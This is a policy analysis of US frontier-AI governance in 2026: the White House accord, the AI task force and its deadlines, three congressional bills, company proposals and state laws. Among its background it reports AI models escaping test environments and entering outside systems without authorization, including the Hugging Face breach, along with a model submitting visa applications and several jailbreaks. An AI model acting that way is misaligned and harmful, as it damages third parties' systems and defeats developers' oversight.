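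Running the test 100 times, with 50 successes as the limit, would cut the same model's chance of failing from 37% to about 3%. This takes more computing power but is otherwise easy. Repetition does not help if the test measures the wrong thing, or if testers with better tools would get a higher score.

This is not a reason to prefer the current arrangement, because officials' classified tests are subject to the same errors and developers cannot check those tests. A standards body could publish the margin of error and order a second round of tests when a score falls near the limit. Cato suggests provisional certificates that would give developers a fixed time to repair minor defects. A developer with a borderline result would then have some extra work to do but could keep its launch date.

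### The electricity grid's regulator

Google cited another private regulator, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), as a precedent. NERC writes reliability standards for the power grid. Utilities founded its predecessor in 1968, three years after a blackout across the north-eastern United States, and for decades the standards were voluntary. After about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power in August 2003, investigators found that companies had broken several of the standards and recommended making them compulsory.

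Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which already regulated electricity transmission, chose NERC for the job in 2006. NERC submitted 107 standards, and FERC approved 83 of them in March 2007. They became binding that June, 22 months after the law passed. If Congress created an AI body in March 2027, its first standards would become binding in early 2029 on the same timetable. NERC, however, had almost 40 years of voluntary rules to draw on.

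New standards can take even longer. In July 2016 FERC told NERC to write one on the security of the software and equipment that utilities buy. NERC's draft needed a two-thirds vote of the industry, and it reached FERC in September 2017. FERC approved it in October 2018, and utilities had to comply from October 2020, more than four years after the order.

NERC can draft standards quickly when it has to. In March 2014, after gunmen damaged a California substation, FERC gave NERC 90 days to draft a physical security standard, and NERC finished in under 80. FERC's approval and the time allowed for utilities to prepare took another 16 months. An AI law would therefore need deadlines for federal approval as well as for drafting.

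FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to address a particular problem, but it cannot rewrite the standard. FERC has more power over standards than the FTC had over horseracing rules in 2020, because it can reject a standard as contrary to the public interest. But the SEC's power to change FINRA's rules directly has already survived in court, so it is a safer model for Congress to copy.

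NERC's penalties take effect no sooner than 31 days after it files them with FERC, which gives FERC time to step in. A similar waiting period would suit an AI company accused of poor record-keeping, but it would be too long if a model were helping people hack into hospitals. An AI law would therefore also need to give federal officials an emergency power, with a short limit on how long they could use it before giving the developer a hearing.

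A standard that takes four years to write can still be useful for the grid, which changes slowly. AI models change faster. Anthropic released Mythos 5 two months after announcing Mythos Preview. An AI body could still use NERC's slow procedure for rules that should outlast any one model, such as who must submit a model, how long a review may take and how to appeal. These are also the rules that developers now have the most trouble finding out. The tests would need a much faster procedure, with a federal official approving each update within days.

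## The September 2026 accord and the White House task force

A standards body would probably need a law from Congress before it could hold back a model, but companies can make promises without one. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on how the companies should check their own frontier models. Trump then appointed a task force to work with them, and in December the companies accepted their first deadlines. Developers now have dates to plan around and officials to contact, but neither the accord nor the task force has limited the government's power to stop a release.

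### What led to the meeting

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic later reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered outside systems without authorization, and Meta also disclosed a testing incident, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Several developers were also calling for slower development, most vocally Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

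Earlier in September, Trump had suggested that the government would supervise the industry, saying "We're going to watch it closely through the Department of Justice." By the end of the month he wanted the companies to do it, and he told reporters after the meeting that they were "really going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

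Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although a photograph in KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* shows Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the White House that day. Both companies had a large part in the events of 2026. Microsoft lets the Commerce Department test its models, and Amazon's warning led to the shutdown of Fable 5.

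### The four commitments

The document has two official-sounding names, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". (Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) It is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

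- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It watches for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
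- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they found.

If a model under test gets onto the internet and logs into a stranger's server, the company's monitoring should detect and stop it. If that fails, the internal team should find out why, the outside auditor should check the fix, and the board committee should hear about it from all of them.

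The committee matters most when executives do not want to hear a warning. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing. Under the accord, directors would have a separate source of information about such a dispute, though a committee that meets only a few times a year might learn of it too late.

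The companies did not agree on a level of danger at which they must withhold a model, or on common tests to measure it. One company could therefore release a model that another would have withheld, and both would still have kept all four promises. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism either. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that if something went wrong, "their companies are at stake". House Speaker Mike Johnson, who announced it with him, called it a "statement of principles".

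A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, for example when a company violates its own privacy policy. It could try the same argument against a company that announced an audit and never held one. Investors in a listed company could make a similar claim if its statements about safety checks proved false. This gives the companies some incentive to promise only what they are sure they can do.

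### Who the auditors are, and what they check

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could include an accountancy firm, a security laboratory such as Irregular, or a research group that tests models. Each company chooses its own auditor, and published accounts of the accord mention no list of approved firms, required qualifications or common audit standard.

Financial auditing once had some of the same gaps. In 2002, after a run of accounting scandals, Congress required auditors of listed companies to register with an oversight board, follow its standards and stop selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Investors can compare audited balance sheets because the auditors follow the same rules, but six AI audits, each based on the company's own standards, would be much harder to compare.

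The auditor's task under the accord is also narrower than judging whether a model is safe. In OpenAI's own tests in July, its monitoring system caught about 81% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. If OpenAI set its own minimum at 80%, an auditor could correctly report that the system met the company's standard. A government official might still think that missing about one case in five was too many, and the audit would not settle whether the minimum was high enough.

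Trump seemed doubtful about outside inspection. Explaining why he trusted the companies to police themselves, he told reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," because they are so complex. The auditors that the companies have now promised to hire face the same difficulty.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, on October 4. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The three vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence; and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who took over the federal personnel office in 2025. Trump included Ferguson even though he had left the FTC off his September 29 list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

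Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, predicted that Clayton would implicitly approve the six companies setting up a similar body for AI. Nguyen cited a line in the accord encouraging them to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

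The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter. That started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle the technology, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Counted from that day, the period ends on February 12, 2027. The members also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported.

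*Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided the work. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

The leaders had demanded such warnings even before the charter. According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force responded by telling AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the developers. The leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility", but they did not say in that warning what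 would happen to a company that reported late.

Officials have good reason to want these reports, because a model that escapes one company's test environment may be inside someone else's network within minutes, and the victim may not know. But a company that reports a problem gives officials grounds to restrict its model. Aviation regulators deal with this conflict by limiting the penalty. A US pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. A similar rule for AI incidents would encourage companies to report early and make the consequences of reporting somewhat more predictable.

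The number of reports could also be a problem. Testers kept finding jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and if companies report every one, officials will need a way to decide which are serious. The severity scale that Anthropic has been drafting with other companies could provide one.

### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord had no dates when the companies signed it. On December 3, their representatives met Clayton, the three vice-chairs and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and agreed on dates. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them from the White House's statement.

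| Deadline | What each company has said it will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

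The companies are also to produce cybersecurity and biosecurity roadmaps by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

The deadlines mostly cover preparations rather than results. A company meets the auditor deadline by hiring an auditor, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the audit. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new controls are supposed to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", but that nobody has defined those areas or set a date for the controls to be fully in operation.

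The deadlines are also in an awkward order. An auditor hired on December 31 could wait a month for the company to finish the standards that the audit is meant to apply. The board committee is to review compliance by the same day those standards are due, so the directors may have no audit findings to discuss at their first meeting. They could still usefully spend that meeting approving the standards and telling the auditor what to examine.

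Faisal reports that the task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that Thomas wanted to turn into a self-regulator. With a shared channel, all the companies should hear about a new request at the same time. But the Forum's membership does not match the list of signatories. Microsoft helped found the Forum in 2023 but did not sign the accord, while xAI signed but was not a Forum member when Thomas wrote in April.

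Rumours of an AI breakthrough had also raised fears that older encryption was no longer safe. On December 3, the task force and the six companies said jointly that recent advances posed no immediate, widespread threat to it. In June, the government and Anthropic could not agree in public on how dangerous one jailbreak was. A standing group that can produce a shared technical judgement within days would help in such a dispute.

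### Whether the accord limits what the government can do

All the promises in the accord, as reported, come from the companies. Officials did not promise to notify a developer before restricting a model, to finish a review by a certain date or to publish their reasons. Trump signed the accord, but it is voluntary and does not change the Commerce Department's powers under export-control law. The unpublished testing framework is separate, so a company that does everything in the accord could still have its next model delayed by a review under that framework.

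If the accord had existed in June, Anthropic would have had an outside auditor's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards when officials called. That might have helped in an argument over whether the flaw was minor. Amazon's finding could also have reached the government through a reporting system instead of by chance. But the accord has no scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is and doesn't give developers a fixed time to repair one, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could still have sent the same letter.

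Trump's hope that companies will police each other also looks less reassuring after June, when the government forced Fable 5 offline after Amazon and other companies called officials. Rivals may well notice dangers that officials would miss, but they also gain customers when a competitor's product goes offline. A developer would therefore want to know how officials check such a warning before acting on it.

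Clayton is in charge of the task force, so companies now know whom to call first, which was unclear in June. But the NSA's director still decides which models the testing framework covers. None of the task force's four leaders comes from Commerce or the Treasury, which both played large parts in the June interventions, so a developer could have Clayton's full support and still be unsure what Lutnick would do.

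Some of the task force's leaders work for agencies that have other dealings with the companies. Ferguson's agency has an inquiry that Anthropic listed as a risk in its share prospectus. Michael works for the Pentagon, which Anthropic is fighting in court over the supply-chain label, and he is building the system through which Anthropic is supposed to report its own failures. Neither official would necessarily misuse a report, but these dealings give a company's lawyers reason to read each one carefully before sending it, while the task force wants to be notified immediately.

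The same lapse could hurt Anthropic more than its competitors. If Anthropic failed to report a serious incident, Commerce could argue that the company had broken its June 30 commitments and restore the licence requirement on its models. Google has no known agreement of that kind, so a late report from Google would at first only anger the task force.

### How people received it

Founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week in October were "ebullient" about the White House's approach, which the Associated Press, in a story carried by KQED, summed up as not regulating AI at all. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the accord made federal policy more predictable, because most start-ups do not build frontier models and were never likely to receive a letter like Anthropic's. They were pleased to be spared new rules, while OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for a clear process. The AP also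 concluded that the country was further from governing AI than a few years earlier.

Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord a positive step towards self-regulation but wrote that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. Londoño had earlier criticised the government's secret review as disguised licensing. The two views are consistent, since the accord puts the companies in charge of their own checks without abolishing the review.

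Nguyen also thought self-regulation could work, but not if the six companies decide for themselves what safety means. He expected them to concentrate on whether AI can improve itself, how well it can help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and how controllable it is. Security agencies would also want to know whether a model can work out classified information, and civil-society groups would want to know whether it leaks personal data. Nguyen proposed that a national laboratory help choose what to measure, and that banks, hospitals and public-interest groups advise on the standards. Involving more participants would make the standards more credible, but writing them would probably take longer.

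Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the approach. He told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm was through "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" that lead companies to make unsafe decisions. OpenAI already faces a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. The plaintiffs say it broke a California computer-fraud law and cannot excuse itself on the grounds that the models acted autonomously. A judgment against OpenAI would put more pressure on the industry than the accord does, but it could take years, and other developers could not safely use it to predict their own liability in later cases.

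Zuckerberg answered the charge that the accord is too weak by saying that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do" and that "this is a start". The text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The December deadlines give his answer some support, since the accord originally had no dates and gained several within about nine weeks. So far, though, each addition has given the companies more to do, and none has committed officials to anything a developer could hold them to. The task force has until mid-February to propose obligations for the government.

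## Bills in Congress, company proposals and state law

Congress could place duties on officials as well as companies, which the accord does not do. By early December 2026, its members had put forward three detailed proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ on who does the testing, whether a developer must wait for approval, and how much discretion officials have.

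### What a statute can add

The June order against Anthropic rested on an existing statute, the Export Control Reform Act, which gives the Commerce Department broad powers and exempts most decisions made under it from the usual federal rules on public comment and court review. A new law would make officials more predictable only if it specified when they may stop a model, for how long, and what the developer can do in response.

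Under most regulatory statutes, an agency has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain its final choice. A company can ask a court to set aside a rule or decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. Export-control law lacks these procedures. Developers had no chance to comment on the testing framework that officials finished in July and never published.

A statute also lasts longer than an executive order. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting requirement on his first day back in office, but repealing an act of Congress takes a vote of both houses and usually the president's signature. A hostile president could still appoint officials who barely enforce the law, and Congress could refuse to fund it.

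Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants federal legislation partly because of how the government acts without it. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI writes that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The public record shows two restricted models and a series of messages clearing early partners, which does not establish that this happens regularly, but the claim that the criteria are unspecified is harder to dispute.

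### Trahan's FRONTIER Act

Trahan's bill began as a joint effort with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws, according to LawAI. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to join him. In early June they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, and in late July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, Targeted News Service reported. Obernolte has not signed on to the update, though Trahan says they are still talking.

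The update keeps the regulator, the outside evaluators and the power to block a model, but it no longer overrides stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. The July bill shows in detail how such a system could work. As Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains, it sorts companies into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the ones below it:

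- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It must publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, register with the regulator, and pay for a yearly independent audit.
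- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. It must also hire an independent verification organization to assess its safeguards continuously.

A company can work out its tier from its accounts and training records. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the regulator raise the tier thresholds with at least 180 days' notice, but not lower them. This protects small companies from surprises. But as training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model might need less computing than the threshold, and the regulator could not extend the law to cover it.

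A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license private evaluators, called independent verification organizations. They would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Competent evaluators could easily disagree about that, and each would propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation considers this flexibility a strength, because Congress would not be writing detailed technical standards into law. Capitol Releases reproduced an endorsement from a member of the Carnegie Endowment's technology team, who called outside evaluation a good way to build capacity "beyond exec branch scrambles". But a developer would learn its obligations from its evaluator, and a competitor with a different evaluator might face an easier test. The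 bill would partly guard against lenient evaluators by revoking an evaluator's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

Under the July bill, developers would not need permission to release a model, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, including the developer's internal use of it, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

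The Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting 45 days, on a preliminary finding. A final order would need a full written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal district court in Washington. If a final order followed a provisional one, the two could keep a model off the market for 135 days on one full finding.

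If the bill had been law on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could still have stopped Fable 5 that evening. The bill normally requires notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent. A provisional order could also have covered the full 18-day shutdown. But Lutnick would have had to connect the jailbreak to a possible disaster on the scale the bill describes, and Anthropic would have known what it had to do to restore the model.

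Anthropic's main defence, that weaker models could do the same thing, might have failed under the bill. The bill excludes risks from information that people can easily find elsewhere, but not if the other source is a foundation model, a broad category that includes all the models Anthropic tested. The company could have relied instead on the bill's definition of weapons assistance, which covers only help that "is not publicly available", so lawyers would have had specific wording to argue about.

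The July bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause is the strongest protection in any published proposal against a repeat of what happened in June, but an official could argue that it did not apply to a restriction based on possible use by foreign military intelligence, the reason cited in Lutnick's letter. If Trahan's final text leaves the clause out, Commerce would gain the new power and keep its old ones.

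*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, called the July version "a visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement powers. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Without one, officials would depend on evaluators and the companies themselves to learn about a hidden danger. The regulator would have 180 days to write its main rules, and companies would need their frameworks and auditors in place within a year of passage.

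### Schiff's MONITOR Act

Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 as part of what his office called a major AI safety package, according to Targeted News Service. He was one of the five senators who had asked the administration in August how it decides to restrict a model. In September, he praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and said a law should require every company to have them (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

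The bill would create a licensing system in which independent verification organizations evaluate advanced models and developers cannot release a model without approval. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Even some critics of licensing, such as Londoño of the Cato Institute, thought the informal version might be worse.

A developer would know that it had to wait, but the length of the wait would depend on the deadline for a decision and on what happened if the regulator missed it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block one. If CAISI did not finish in time, the developer could go ahead. The institute concluded that CAISI's capacity to keep up would limit the strength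 of such a review.

In a licensing system, a shortage of testers delays developers' sales rather than weakening the review, because a model can't be sold until it has been reviewed. Congress could divide the risk by letting the regulator extend a missed deadline once, for a fixed period and with written reasons. After that, the developer could release the model unless officials had found a specific danger.

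### The SAFE AI Act

Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of their bill on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Maloy, from Utah, is the only Republican sponsoring any of the three current proposals. Jacobs said in the announcement, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

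Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs describes the emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors also promise civil penalties and due process.

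CAISI could go further and regulate the speed of development. It could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them, and to maintain a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A company might then have to slow down work on its next model even if its current one had passed every test, so it could not predict the slowdown from its test results.

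The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This would settle whether a company can avoid liability because its models acted on their own, which is one of the questions in the lawsuit over OpenAI's Hugging Face breach. Developers would still not know how much they would have to pay.

Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, while the Secretary's emergency power would start almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. It would also be a problem for developers, because the Secretary could halt a model before the standards meant to show them how to avoid a halt took effect.

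CAISI would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards, since even the electricity grid's first compulsory standards took 22 months. Congress could shorten the awkward period by starting the emergency power at the same time as the rules on hearings and time limits, and telling CAISI to publish interim standards within a few months.

### How much the bills leave to officials

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
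|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government staff inside the companies |
| What a developer needs before release | No federal approval, but officials can block a dangerous model | Approval | A government test, and compliance with federal standards |
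| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval depends on the licensing system | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act would give officials the least say over ordinary releases and the SAFE AI Act the most, because under the latter CAISI would write the standards, test models against them and possibly limit the pace of development. Companies can plan more easily around an agency with wide power to write rules than around one with wide power to decide individual cases. An agency that publishes a strict standard has to apply it until it changes the standard, and companies can see the change coming. MONITOR's effect on planning would therefore depend on how much discretion its approval criteria left the regulator.

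It also matters whether the evaluators are private or work for the government. In June, answering questions about the earlier draft, Trahan's office argued that private evaluators are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testers might be faster and more independent than a private industry that does not yet exist. Government testers would also spare developers from dealing with evaluators that use different methods, but Congress would have to pay for them. The June draft would have raised CAISI's funding from $15 million to $100 million a year, somewhat more than the Institute for Progress thought CAISI needed for its existing work.

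All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the letter to Anthropic. That should reduce confusion over which agency is in charge, but only if the National Security Agency and the White House stop running a separate review.

### What the companies asked for

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June. It called for a new agency with power to test frontier models and block the release of any that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). To keep evaluators independent, the company suggested assigning them to developers at random. It also wanted whistleblower protections throughout the industry, and would accept federal law overriding state law only if the federal law was at least as strong as the framework.

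In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company said the bill represented its June proposals, but the bill's test for blocking a model was narrower than the one proposed in June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on results.

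Those numbers closely match the ones in the July FRONTIER Act. The larger difference is that Trahan and Obernolte would have let the Commerce Secretary stop a model and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would ask a judge to block the model (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). Judges can issue temporary orders within hours when a danger is obvious, but officials would need to have evidence ready, and they gave Anthropic almost none in June.

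Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates were "viscerally angry", and the company said it would rewrite part of the bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. He is probably right, because export-control law sets no minimum number of casualties. But the bill's high casualty threshold would also have protected Anthropic from another order like the one in June. Officials could rarely use such a law, which would make it very predictable for developers but leave the public with little protection.

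OpenAI asked for less in its public policy agenda. It wants CAISI to become the government's main testing body, but does not say whether CAISI should be able to stop a release. The agenda therefore does not specify how a review like the one OpenAI complained about in June should end. OpenAI also wants every state law to require a safety framework, independent audits and incident reporting. It calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which state laws lead up to a national standard and the federal government keeps the national security reviews.

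Other companies disagree about whether there should be a review. Google proposed its own industry-funded body. In 2023, Microsoft suggested licensing powerful models, and its president, Brad Smith, has criticised the current system as "regulation without transparent or complete rules". Meta rejects review before release. Mark Zuckerberg would instead give officials technical staff and access to models during training, and argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. Early access would give officials more time to raise concerns, but they may not be able to tell from a partly trained model what the finished one can do.

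In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for much more than his company's draft bill did. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. His proposals have much in common with the SAFE AI Act, which also covers development inside the company.

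Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was getting the government to write rules in its favour. The charge has some merit. Anthropic can afford evaluators and compliance staff that a new competitor could not, and its leaked draft shows that the company looks after its own interests when it writes legislation.

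But a compulsory wait between models would set back the leading companies the most, since they have the strongest models to build with. Congress can also protect smaller developers directly, as the July FRONTIER Act did by requiring outside verification only from companies that had spent at least $10 billion. All the current bills give officials more power than Anthropic's draft did, so if the company was trying to write its own rules, it had not succeeded by early December.

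### State laws on frontier models

Developers already have some public rules to plan around. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and review it every year. Before releasing or substantially changing a frontier model, a developer must publish a report on its capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat.

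New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, largely follows California's thresholds. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Illinois passed SB 315, which Trahan's office describes as closely related to the California and New York laws. The duties overlap enough that one compliance programme could cover most of them. For instance, a company that reports every serious incident within 24 hours will meet both California's and New York's deadlines.

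SB 53 requires a developer to disclose its own framework and be honest about it, and California's attorney general can seek penalties if the developer does not comply. The developer does not need the state's approval before a release.

Small differences in wording between federal and state rules still cause trouble. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compared the June federal draft with the California and New York laws. Under the state laws, for example, a catastrophic risk has to involve deaths or damage from a "single incident", but the federal draft had no such limit. The state laws also count it as a safety incident when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the draft did not. The July bill added both points, bringing the federal definitions closer to the state ones companies already had to follow.

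The next round of state laws is much harder to predict. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator have proposed "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported that other California legislators opened their new session in December with bills on self-improving AI and independent oversight of frontier developers. A company planning a data centre or a two-year research programme has to guess which of these bills will pass and whether Congress will override them.

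### The federal order against state AI laws

Trump tried to reduce the number of state rules with an executive order on December 11, 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules on AI models' outputs.

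The order could not cancel any state law, because only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can override one. The Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that a law is already invalid. It could argue that California is regulating business in other states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though the ban mainly affected farmers elsewhere. Like that ban, SB 53 treats companies inside and outside California the same way.

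The order's other methods have similar weaknesses. Congress set the terms of the broadband programme, so an agency cannot freely add conditions to the funding. The FCC regulates communications networks, and nobody has shown convincingly that its authority extends to AI models. An FTC policy statement explains how the agency reads the law but does not bind the states.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that federal officials have opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. This adds to developers' uncertainty. They must obey California's SB 53 unless a court blocks it, because the state can penalise violations, but a later ruling could make the compliance programmes they are paying for unnecessary.

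### Why the new bills leave stronger state laws alone

Congress could settle the matter through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The June draft would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years but let them regulate how people use AI. AI safety advocacy groups opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that ARI ran ads in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

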